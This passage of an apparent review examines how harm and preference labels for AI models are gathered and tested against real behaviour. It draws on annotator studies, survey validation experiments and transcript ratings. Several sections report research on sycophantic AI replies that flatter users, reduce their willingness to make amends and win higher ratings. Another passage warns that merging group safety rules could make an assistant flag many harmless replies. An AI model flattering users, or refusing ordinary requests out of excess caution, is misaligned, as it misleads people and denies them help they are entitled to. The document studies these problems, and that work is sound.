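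*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports how three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health. One gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, and scored 92% of the replies 2 out of 5. Another accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as sufficient. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4, and an average of 3 would represent neither judgment.

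The researchers call this an irreducible conflict of values. I think it came partly from a gap in the instructions, because a rule about whether replies need an explicit reminder would have removed much of the difference. Someone would still have had to decide which psychiatrist the rule should follow, and people who average the scores make that decision without noticing.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate these causes in the DICES data. For each respondent, they trained a simple model that learned rules of the form "unsafe if these features occur together". They then looked for rules missing from a similar model of the expert labels. Some respondents had marked conversations unsafe because the *user* behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed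 the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, a case the policy did not clearly cover. Millennials were also more likely than older respondents to call the reply unsafe when a user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject.

Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding and a clearer policy can settle an ambiguous case, but neither removes a difference in values. The evidence is strongest for misunderstanding, because the task had a stated target and some people judged something else. The examples of group differences come from very few conversations. With only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of features, some rules will fit by chance.

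Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. This would protect minorities from being outvoted, but it could make an assistant far too cautious. If ten groups each independently flagged a random 5% of harmless replies, the combined model would flag about 40% of them.

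### Quotas, weights and countries

Quotas ensure that a study includes enough people from small groups to compare them with others. But if the groups are equal in size in the study but not in the population, the overall average will be misleading. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, and 70% of its members call a reply harmful, compared with 36% of everyone else. Then 39% of the population calls the reply harmful. In a study with equal numbers from the two groups, 53% would call it harmful, and the majority label would change from "not harmful" to "harmful".

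Weighting corrects this by counting each answer in proportion to the share of the population it represents, but it makes the average less precise. The weighted average of 540 respondents, 270 from each group, is only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 330. Weighting can't correct for views that nobody in the sample holds, or for traits that the researchers didn't measure. It is also wrong to weight by population share if the label is meant to represent people exposed to the harm, since their answers should then count for more than that share.

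Even a fairly large study may have few ratings of each vignette from a small group. In the 144-vignette design, a group making up a tenth of the 540 respondents would have 54 people and supply about three ratings per vignette. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 14 points for the group's average on one vignette and about 3.4 points for the difference between its averages for two types of reply. Researchers could therefore tell whether the group objects more than others to full instructions, but not which individual replies it considers harmful.

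*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) is a larger study with the same limitation. It divided respondents into 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity and collected 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and an AI-generated image. That is only about one response per group for each pair.

Groups may also use a rating scale differently, so that a 70 from one means the same as a 50 from another. Mishra and colleagues propose checking whether a respondent's scores track severity, meaning that the respondent gives higher scores to items that trained raters, or the rest of the crowd, more often judge unsafe. They suggest using this check to select raters. Because it compares respondents with other people, however, a strict filter could remove those who are consistent but hold a minority view.

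Comparisons between countries often rely on very small panels. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three bilingual annotators who have lived in a place judge each reply by the laws and social norms there. Labels may differ between countries because the laws differ, even if people's values do not. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two annotators per country check the test items and discarded any item that either annotator failed on a basic check. This removes badly written items, but it may also remove items that divide people within a country.

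With three annotators per country, chance can easily produce what looks like a cultural difference. Suppose a third of the people in each of two countries would call a reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators would call it unsafe 26% of the time, so the two countries' majority labels would differ 38% of the time even though their populations hold the same views. With 101 annotators in each country, the labels would almost never differ.

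## Comparing vignette answers with what people do

Careful respondents from the right population can still be wrong about how they would behave. A user who reads a vignette about a refusal may say they would accept it, but then rephrase the request several times when an assistant actually refuses them. *Behavioural validity* is how far answers about hypothetical cases match what people do in real ones. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, including studies of citizenship votes, job applications and misdirected emails.

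### What a fair comparison needs

In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues define hypothetical bias as the deviation in a result caused by people choosing in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. Survey answers can also differ from what people do for other reasons. Suppose 20% of the public say they would stop using an assistant that refused to answer a medical question, but only 2% of a company's subscribers cancel after such a refusal. Subscribers may be more loyal than the public, or the vignette may have made the refusal sound blunter than usual. Some respondents may have meant only that they would take their medical questions elsewhere.

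A fair test therefore needs the same population, information and outcome in the vignette and in real life. Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, recommend keeping everything constant except whether the researchers record an intention or an action. The researchers also need to identify what caused the real decision, which is hard because real cases rarely vary one detail at a time. For example, a company can see that someone cancelled their subscription after the assistant refused a request without knowing whether the refusal or the price was the reason.

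Few studies compare hypothetical choices with choices that researchers observed without influencing people. Only 7 of the comparisons that Haghani and colleagues reviewed did this. Another 39 compared a hypothetical experiment with one that had some real consequences, such as having to pay.

### Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. They received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to test surveys, because they knew what information voters had received about thousands of applicants.

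In 2014 the researchers showed profiles of invented applicants to 1,979 Swiss citizens, randomly sampled from the same municipalities. The profiles varied seven details that closely matched those in the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five designs. In two designs, respondents saw one applicant at a time, described in a paragraph or a table. In two others, they saw a pair, again described in paragraphs or a table, and accepted or rejected each applicant. In the fifth, they saw a pair in a table and had to choose between them. To match the original voters, the researchers analysed only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

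In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than to reject otherwise similar Dutch applicants. High education reduced rejections by about 3 points, while sex and age had almost no effect. The table compares 21 such effects in the votes with the survey estimates. The last column shows how closely each survey design's predictions for the real applicants followed predictions based on the votes.

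| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Effects that differed significantly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in a table | 2 | 9 | 4 of 21 | 0.75 |
| Pair in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.58 |
| Pair in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 4 of 21 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 7 of 21 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 9 of 21 | 0.44 |
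| Students and staff, forced choice | 7 | 28 | 14 of 21 | 0.23 |

Paired tables reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, and paired paragraphs fell 5 to 8 points short of it. Single paragraphs, the usual form of a vignette, looked the most like the leaflets but had the most significant errors and the lowest correlation in the main sample. They showed no statistically clear penalty for any origin, even though origin was the main influence on the votes.

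The average error of 4 points makes the single paragraphs look more accurate than they were, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that found no effects would be nearly right about those. For example, if four of the 21 real effects were 17 points and the rest were 1 point, a survey that found no effect in any of the 21 cases would also have an average error of about 4 points.

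Even the best design, the paired tables, underestimated how often voters reject applicants. It predicted that they would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. The other designs that let people accept or reject freely did no better. The forced-choice design came closer only because it fixes the rejection rate at 50%.

The researchers also gave the forced-choice task to students and staff at a university in Zurich, who penalised German applicants by 10 points but did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that a sample must match the population whose behaviour it is meant to predict. The result doesn't show that these respondents misjudged themselves, because they might have chosen the same way in an actual vote.

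### Why pairs did better than single cases

Hainmueller and colleagues think that showing applicants in pairs made respondents pay more attention. With single paragraphs, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 70% for single tables, 63% for paired paragraphs and 56% for paired tables. Respondents who accept everyone without reading make the measured effects smaller, because their answers don't depend on the applicant. Respondents in the paired designs also spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty.

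This evidence is weaker than it looks because ten tasks with pairs contain 20 applicants, while ten tasks with single profiles contain only 10. People who reject applicants only occasionally are more likely to reject at least one of 20 than at least one of 10, so fewer of them would accept everyone in the paired tasks even if they read no more carefully. They also spent 60% more time on twice as many applicants, which is about 20% less time on each.

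Indifference may not explain the whole shortfall. In the paired tables, 44% of respondents rejected someone, compared with 28% in the single paragraphs. If those who did penalised origin equally in both designs, a 17-point penalty in the paired tables would shrink to about 11 points in the single paragraphs, which would still be large. Pairs may also have helped by making differences between applicants easier to see.

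For a developer, the choice between paired designs matters as much as the advantage of using pairs. Preference pairs force a choice between two replies, and in the Swiss study forced choices exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. Preference pairs also don't record whether respondents find either reply acceptable. Showing two replies side by side and asking whether each is acceptable would keep the comparison and let respondents reject both. The study compared formats for only one kind of decision, so it is untested whether this would improve harm judgments.

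### The same German employers, twice

Forster and Neugebauer avoided one weakness of the Swiss study by surveying the employers whose behaviour they had observed. In 2022 they sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 companies offering apprenticeships in Germany and recorded which applications led to an invitation to an interview or assessment. The applicants had German or Turkish names. Some had only the Abitur, the German school qualification for university entrance, while others had also started a degree and dropped out.

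Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same employers to an online survey. The 480 who completed it (16%) each saw eight invented applicants, for a total of 3,840 vignettes. Each vignette had a short cover letter, a CV and an abbreviated school certificate. Employers first rated how likely they were to invite each applicant, then saw all eight on one page and decided whom to invite.

| | Real applications | Survey |
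|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of dropping out of a degree, compared with the Abitur only | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |

The name effect was clear in the real applications and absent from the survey. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the true gap is plausibly between about 2.5 and 11.5 points. The effect of dropping out had opposite signs in the survey and the real applications. The real effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but it differed significantly from the survey effect. The overall invitation rates were fairly close, but this may be a coincidence, because the survey included applicants with both weaker and stronger records than those in the real applications.

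Forster and Neugebauer had expected vignette answers to match behavior better on education than on ethnicity, because employers have no reason to hide a preference about qualifications. They had also expected honest and careful respondents to predict behavior better. They divided the employers into three groups by their tendency to give socially desirable answers, then again by the time they spent on each vignette, and again by their attitude to surveys. None of the groups showed the 7-point penalty. The questionnaire on socially desirable answers was only moderately consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is the maximum), so it may have been too crude to identify the honest respondents. Still, a developer can't count on a few screening questions to find people whose stated intentions predict what they do.

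The results also stayed much the same when the researchers analysed only each employer's first vignette, only respondents who chose apprentices on their own, or only those who found the profiles realistic. Counting only real applications sent to employers who later took the survey made no difference, so the low response rate probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. The real applicants all had satisfactory grades and parents of middling social status, while the survey varied both. Only 8% of the vignettes matched the real applications on grades, status and education, and employers saw most of those after vignettes that didn't match. The names and photos also differed. Employers in the survey could be identified, and they knew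 that researchers were watching.

In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) point out that some of these differences are unavoidable. Employers would have become suspicious if they had seen the same applicant again, and a survey that copied every feature of a real application would be another field experiment. Adding controls for the names and photos in the survey left the results almost unchanged.

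Pickett's point about the range of applicants is a good one and may explain the education effect. Someone who left university may look different beside applicants with weaker school qualifications than among an employer's usual applicants. But the same argument limits how useful vignettes are to developers. If an effect carries over to real life only when every other detail has the same range in both settings, a developer can't rely on it, because nobody knows the exact mix of requests an assistant will receive.

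### Emails, land disputes and electric shocks

Petzold and Wolbring solved the problem of matching people by assigning them at random. They recruited 280 students in Mannheim and sent half of them a real email that was obviously meant for someone else. The intended recipient had a German or Arabic name and had supposedly won either a full-time scholarship of €897 a month or a book scholarship of €100 a month. The other half saw pictures of such emails in a survey and rated how likely they would be to alert the sender.

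In the survey, 66.5% of answers were "very likely", the top of the scale, but only 37.9% of the students who were sent the email alerted the sender. Hypothetical bias may not explain the whole gap. Survey respondents were told to imagine that they had opened the message, but spam filters could have caught some of the real emails.

The larger scholarship made students more willing to help in both settings, but it raised the real response rate by about 20 percentage points and the survey rating by only 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Most respondents had already given the top rating, which left little room for a larger effect in the survey. The recipient's name had no significant effect in either setting, which Petzold and Wolbring count as agreement. However, the field experiment had only 140 students, and its estimate of the name effect had a standard error of about 9 percentage points. It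 could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one German employers imposed.

*Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma, 2020) reports a less favourable result from a survey on land disputes in rural China, which covered 1,897 residents of three provinces. Respondents were more likely to say they would take legal action in a hypothetical dispute than people in real disputes were to have taken it. The overestimate was largest for demanding steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. The hypothetical and real cases also led to different conclusions about whether political connections and legal knowledge encourage people to act. The real-world data have flaws too, because they rely on people's reports of their past, and political connections were not randomly assigned.

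Moral psychologists have tried to stage trolley problems in real life. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets led students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine would supposedly give the five mice a very painful shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do. They were twice as likely to choose not to press the button as the 192 who faced the cages.

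The students who faced the cages had also answered ten standard dilemmas a week or two earlier, and those answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. This comparison is less fair than the first, because someone can have different views about sacrificing people and shocking mice. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, also objected that the difference between how well the dilemmas predicted real and hypothetical decisions about the mice was not statistically significant.

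In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment with human victims, participants' answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. They could let two people receive painful electric shocks or shock a third person instead. The people facing the shocks were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. A 2024 version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants. When they faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the harm more evenly, a reason that would not arise in a vignette about a single choice.

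People don't always act for the greater good when a choice becomes real. Bostyn and colleagues cite *What we say and what we do*, an earlier study in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. In both that experiment and the one with mice, people were more reluctant to cause harm in the hypothetical version.

### What separates the successes from the failures

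The survey experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Real decision | Cost of acting | Did the effects match? | Level in survey and reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hainmueller and colleagues, paired tables | Reject a citizenship application | Low | Mostly | 21% and 37% |
| Petzold and Wolbring | Report a misdirected email | Low | In direction | 66.5% and 37.9% |
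| Forster and Neugebauer | Invite an applicant | High | No | 59% and 54% |
| Whiting and Ma | Take legal action over land | Often high | Partly different | Survey too high |

Realistic materials are not enough to make vignette answers predict behaviour well. The German employers saw CVs and certificates, but their answers predicted behaviour less well than Swiss answers based on a plain table. In Switzerland, answers given in the format closest to the leaflets also predicted behaviour poorly. Side-by-side comparison isn't enough either, since the German employers made their final decisions with all eight applicants on one page.

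The temptation to give a respectable answer on a sensitive topic may not explain why the employers' survey showed no penalty for Turkish names. Swiss respondents revealed discrimination by origin in the paired tables, even though their constitution forbids it. Sensitivity also can't explain the mismatch on education.

The burden of acting fits the pattern better. An interview takes an employer's time, and a lawsuit takes money and nerve, but saying yes in a survey takes none of these. By contrast, a Swiss voter could accept or reject an applicant with equally little effort, and replying to an email takes a minute.

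In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold (2026) reviewed 16 validation studies on subjects including hiring, deviant behaviour, mobility and digital privacy. Where acting required little sacrifice or social norms were weak, vignette answers often reflected the right influences on behaviour but overstated how many people would act. Where acting required a large sacrifice and norms were strong, the answers were wrong about both.

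This is a useful guide, but sixteen studies are few for testing a theory with two factors, and the reviewers classified them after the results were known. The classification also leaves room for judgment. Petzold and Wolbring grouped the Swiss votes with situations that mostly involve few normative expectations, while Hainmueller and colleagues call the naturalisation of immigrants a politically sensitive issue in Switzerland. The theory still fits this case because voting takes little effort, but with enough flexibility it could fit almost any result.

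If this pattern holds for AI, vignettes should show fairly well which style of refusal makes users more likely to continue a conversation. They should be much worse at predicting whether someone in distress will follow an assistant's advice to call a doctor, because people know they ought to call but may find it difficult. They should also be poor at estimating how many users would ask for help tracking a former partner, since few people will admit to it.

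Survey researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would do, asking them to swear an oath of honesty, or telling them that the results will influence a real decision. They can also ask respondents how certain they are and discount uncertain answers. Haghani and colleagues found that such methods generally work, though not equally well, and recommend using at least one. A developer who plans to train on the data can truthfully tell respondents that their answers will affect how an assistant behaves. Much of the research is about how much people would pay for something, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, these methods would improve judgments about AI.

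### When behaviour is the wrong test

Harm labels are usually meant to record what people think an assistant should do, so a developer could object that none of these failures matters. Most people would agree that a driver who says speeding is wrong has stated a norm, even if they often speed.

Forster and Neugebauer recommend continuing to use vignettes to study norms, which was the method's original purpose. If the employers in their study sincerely believe that a Turkish name should make no difference, the survey recorded their norm correctly, and the 7-point penalty shows that they fell short of it. An assistant that screens job applications should follow the survey answer, because training it on the employers' real decisions would teach it to discriminate.

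The objection has limits even for norms, because a vignette that fails to predict behaviour may not measure a norm well either. An employer might privately think the penalty is justified but give the respectable answer, and the survey results would look the same as if the answer were sincere. Inattention also damages both kinds of measurement. If someone accepts ten applicants without reading about them, the answers are as poor a guide to that person's moral judgments as to their behaviour. The advantage of pairs over single vignettes may therefore apply to harm labels, although the Swiss study could check it only against votes.

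Some harm labels also contain a prediction. A respondent who calls a reply about fasting harmful may be stating a norm, that the assistant shouldn't encourage extreme diets, or predicting that readers are likely to hurt themselves. The prediction can be wrong even if a thousand respondents agree on it. Developers should ask about the norm and the prediction separately, and check the prediction against evidence about injuries or the judgment of clinicians.

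The objection mostly fails for preference data. Developers often use preferences to predict which replies users will accept, and those predictions can fail in the same way as an employer's stated intentions. Respondents often judge replies to requests that they didn't write and don't need answered. Someone who isn't waiting for help may prefer a reply with three paragraphs of warnings, while a user with a sick child at midnight may stop reading after the first. If the developer wants to satisfy users, the right test is what users do, which respondents' preferences only estimate.

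Behaviour also needs careful interpretation. Users may keep talking to an assistant because it helps them or because it flatters them, so a developer who wants to protect users shouldn't treat every extra message as a success. But the claim that people will tolerate a more cautious reply is about behaviour, so someone has to test it by observing how people respond to such replies.

A developer could run such a test on harmless variations. Suppose a vignette study finds that explaining a refusal makes people 10 percentage points more likely to say they would accept it. The developer could randomly add the same explanation to half of the real refusals of similar requests and record how many users rephrase the request or leave. The survey would have to recruit from the same users and ask whether they would rephrase or leave. The test could also compare each person's answer with what that person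 later does. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) did this by asking people whether they would donate their social media data and inviting them to do so nine months later.

If about half of users accept a refusal, the test would need roughly 3,100 people in each of four groups (survey and product, with and without the explanation) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the explanation's effect in the survey and its effect in the product. With 140 people per group, the difference would have to be about 24 points for the same chance of detection. The developer also couldn't ethically give randomly chosen people instructions for tracking a former partner to see what happens. For the most dangerous replies, hypothetical cases may be the only ethical way to collect judgments, and developers will have to rely on them for norms without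 directly testing the behaviour they are trying to prevent.

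## Comparing vignette judgments with judgments of real conversations

Watching what users do can test a prediction about behaviour, but it can't show whether a reply was harmful. To check judgments of harm, a developer can compare vignette judgments with judgments of real conversations, which a classifier will have to label once the assistant is in use. However, the people who could judge a conversation each know different things about it.

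### Four ways to judge the same reply

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks an assistant how to get in shape for a big event. The reply recommends gradual weight loss, regular exercise and at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

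| Who judges the reply | What they know | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reading a vignette | The facts the researchers chose to state | Anything else about the user or the conversation |
| Someone reading the transcript | Every word of the conversation | The user's aims and circumstances, unless the user mentioned them |
| The user, just after the conversation | Their own circumstances and what they wanted | Whether the advice is sound and what will come of it |
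| Someone affected, weeks later | What happened | What would have happened after a different reply |

Readers will probably call the reply harmful if a vignette tells them that the teenager has anorexia, but probably won't if they see only the teenager's question in a transcript. The teenager may be delighted with the advice, though their parents may be horrified by it a month later.

The right judge depends on what the label is for. A label for what the assistant should have said has to be based on what the assistant could have known, which is roughly what someone reading the transcript knows. Labeling whether someone came to harm requires evidence about what happened afterwards. Vignettes can blur this distinction. For example, "A user recovering from anorexia asks how to get in shape" leaves unclear whether the user told the assistant about the anorexia, so respondents may blame the assistant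 for ignoring something it never learned. Vignette writers should state where such facts came from.

### Flattery in vignettes and in live chats

The best evidence on how vignettes compare with real conversations comes from research on *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two vignette experiments and one with live chats, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

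In the first vignette experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. Each participant read an AI reply that either sided with them or criticised them, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The second experiment, with 801 people, was similar, except that half the participants believed a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds.

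The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with critical ones.

| | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

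Every effect had the same direction in the vignettes and the live chats, but the live effects were smaller. Sycophancy raised people's sense of being right half as much in the chats as in the first vignette experiment, and reduced their willingness to make amends about a third as much. Compared with the second vignette experiment, the live effect was about two thirds as large for feeling right and about half as large for willingness to make amends. A developer's estimate of how much vignettes exaggerate would therefore depend on which vignette experiment they had run.

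The published differences and percentage changes imply roughly the following averages for the first vignette experiment and the live chats.

| | After a critical reply | After a sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| How right, vignettes | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| How right, live chats | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Willingness to repair, vignettes | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to repair, live chats | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People who received flattery felt about equally right in both settings. The difference came from those who received criticism, who conceded less when the conduct was their own. They may have been defensive, which people imagining someone else's quarrel have little reason to be. For willingness to make amends, most of the difference came from people who received flattery, who were more willing to repair a real relationship than an imaginary one.

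Other differences between the experiments could also explain these patterns. According to a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the vignettes were disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. For the live chats, the researchers asked participants for conflicts similar to four deliberately ambiguous examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Participants in the live chats may therefore have had less to apologise for.

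The samples and the replies differed too. The researchers screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited for the live experiment, mostly or entirely because they had no sufficiently similar conflict to discuss. Vignette participants read a single prepared reply, whereas those in the chats could argue back. The researchers also instructed the chat model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified throughout. Because of these differences, a developer can't assume that every effect found with vignettes would be half as large in real conversations.

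The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how the effects of flattery and criticism differed, but not how far either moved people from what they would have thought without advice.

In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, even though those replies made them less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter people, whether the ratings came from vignettes or from users' own conversations.

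The judgment that the effect is harmful is easy to defend for the vignettes, because outsiders had decided that the poster was in the wrong. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured everything immediately after the advice, so it is unknown whether anyone's relationships suffered.

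### What a judge learns from knowing the user

Even an impartial reader of the whole conversation can miss a danger the user never mentioned. Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They asked three AI models from 2025 for advice on health and money, using questions without personal details. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for these clients.

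The judge was an LLM, OpenAI's o3, and no people scored the replies. These are the average scores across the three models, calculated from the figures that Kempermann and colleagues give in the conference version of the paper:

| Advice | No information about the user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

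When the judge knew the circumstances of highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The questions contained no personal details, so the change came from what the judge knew about the user. For users with low vulnerability, knowing their circumstances raised the score slightly.

Human judges might react more or less strongly than the LLM judge, which the researchers did not check against human experts. The profiles also contained strong hints. The profile writers had instructions to combine several risks in each highly vulnerable client, and had first described how unsafe advice could hurt that client. The study makes it plausible that people would also change their labels after learning about the user, but it can't show by how much.

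A second experiment included one, three or five facts about the user in the question to the assistant. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a judge who knew nothing about the users still gave scores about a point higher. Either the models used the facts poorly or five facts were too few.

The researchers chose the facts in two ways. Professionals ranked 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and regular users of language models ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money, compared with 1.8 for lists drawn at random. The overlap is encouraging, but the users were only predicting what they would disclose.

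### How well outsiders can stand in for users

Developers often have outsiders rate transcripts because the original users are unavailable, as the DICES researchers did with provocative chatbot conversations. If developers want to learn what users thought of a conversation, the outsiders' ratings should at least resemble the users' own.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset with User and Third Party Evaluations* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judgment for 96 chatbot conversations. The user rated how much they liked each conversation, and three outsiders rated it as if they had been the user. The correlation between the user's rating and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for conversations about the user's emotional experiences and 0.35 for conversations about topics such as the piano.

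Part of this mismatch is noise. If two sets of ratings each contain random error, their correlation will be lower than the correlation between the stable opinions behind them. A standard formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set).

Agreement between outsiders in this study was below 0.25 (Krippendorff's alpha). If the reliability of one outsider was 0.25, the reliability of an average of three was 0.50. Numaya and colleagues did not have users rate their conversations twice, but if the reliability of a user's rating was 0.70, the corrected correlations would be about 0.24 and 0.59. They would be higher still if the reliability of one outsider was below 0.25.

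The estimates are also imprecise because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind. The 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.40 for the emotional conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 for the others. The study is too small to establish that outsiders do worse when the subject is personal, though that is plausible.

Averaging ratings from more outsiders reduces the noise in the average. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The outsiders were asked to rate 18 qualities of the conversation from the perspective of the person seeking a recommendation.

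| Quality | Reliability of one outsider | Reliability of about five | Outsiders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | about 10 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | about 23 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | about 30 |

The last column is calculated from the reliability of a single outsider. Müller and colleagues also report a reliability of zero for most qualities under a simpler model, and attribute this to some raters being stricter than others. But the formula behind the table's figures already counts differences in strictness as error, so the two methods should give similar results. The zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

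The study had no ratings from the people who had sought the recommendations, so it can't show whether the outsiders judged those people's satisfaction correctly. The outsiders' ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the recommender again were also correlated, which made these qualities hard to tell apart. If the same happens with harm, a respondent may rate a reply as more harmful partly because it is unhelpful or badly written.

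Language models that read transcripts have a similar difficulty judging what users wanted. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 people hold 200 conversations with AI models and record, for each reply, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. Eleven other models then read the conversations and predicted these answers. All of them were right at least 83% of the time about how users had described a reply, but only 77% to 83% about what users had wanted. The best model identified the user's preferred reply in 65% of comparisons between two replies, where guessing would give 50%.

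### What people say they value and what they reward

Users' stated priorities may not predict which AI replies they will like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tests this on data that other researchers collected in 2023. In that study, 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of AI replies were to them, including safety, factuality and helpfulness. They then wrote their own messages, received replies from up to four models at once and rated each reply from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 replies from 21 models.

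People rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average. But cautious phrases in a reply had almost no effect on its rating, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI lowered it. Each figure below is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, compared with other replies to the same message.

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating |
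|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey had not asked about length, although length had the largest effect. The replies were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, so longer ones may often have contained more information. People might not reward length the same way when every reply runs to several paragraphs.

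The researchers had also expected people who cared more about a quality to give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it, but on average they did not. When a quality was one standard deviation higher among a person's priorities, the weight was only 0.09 points higher (standard error 0.08).

The text features were poor measures of the qualities, so this result doesn't show that people don't know what they want. For example, replies with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to the people who read them. The researchers therefore measured each quality by how strongly other participants perceived it in a model's replies, and the added weight rose to 0.93 points. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that others considered strong on it.

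Respondents in a vignette study may sincerely agree that an assistant should be careful with medical questions, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from this that they want more warnings. They may mean that it should ask what other medicines the user takes. Showing respondents several complete replies would reveal which kind of care they have in mind.

Concrete requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. But personal information did little to help predict individual choices, improving accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people prefer in general.

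### Clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations

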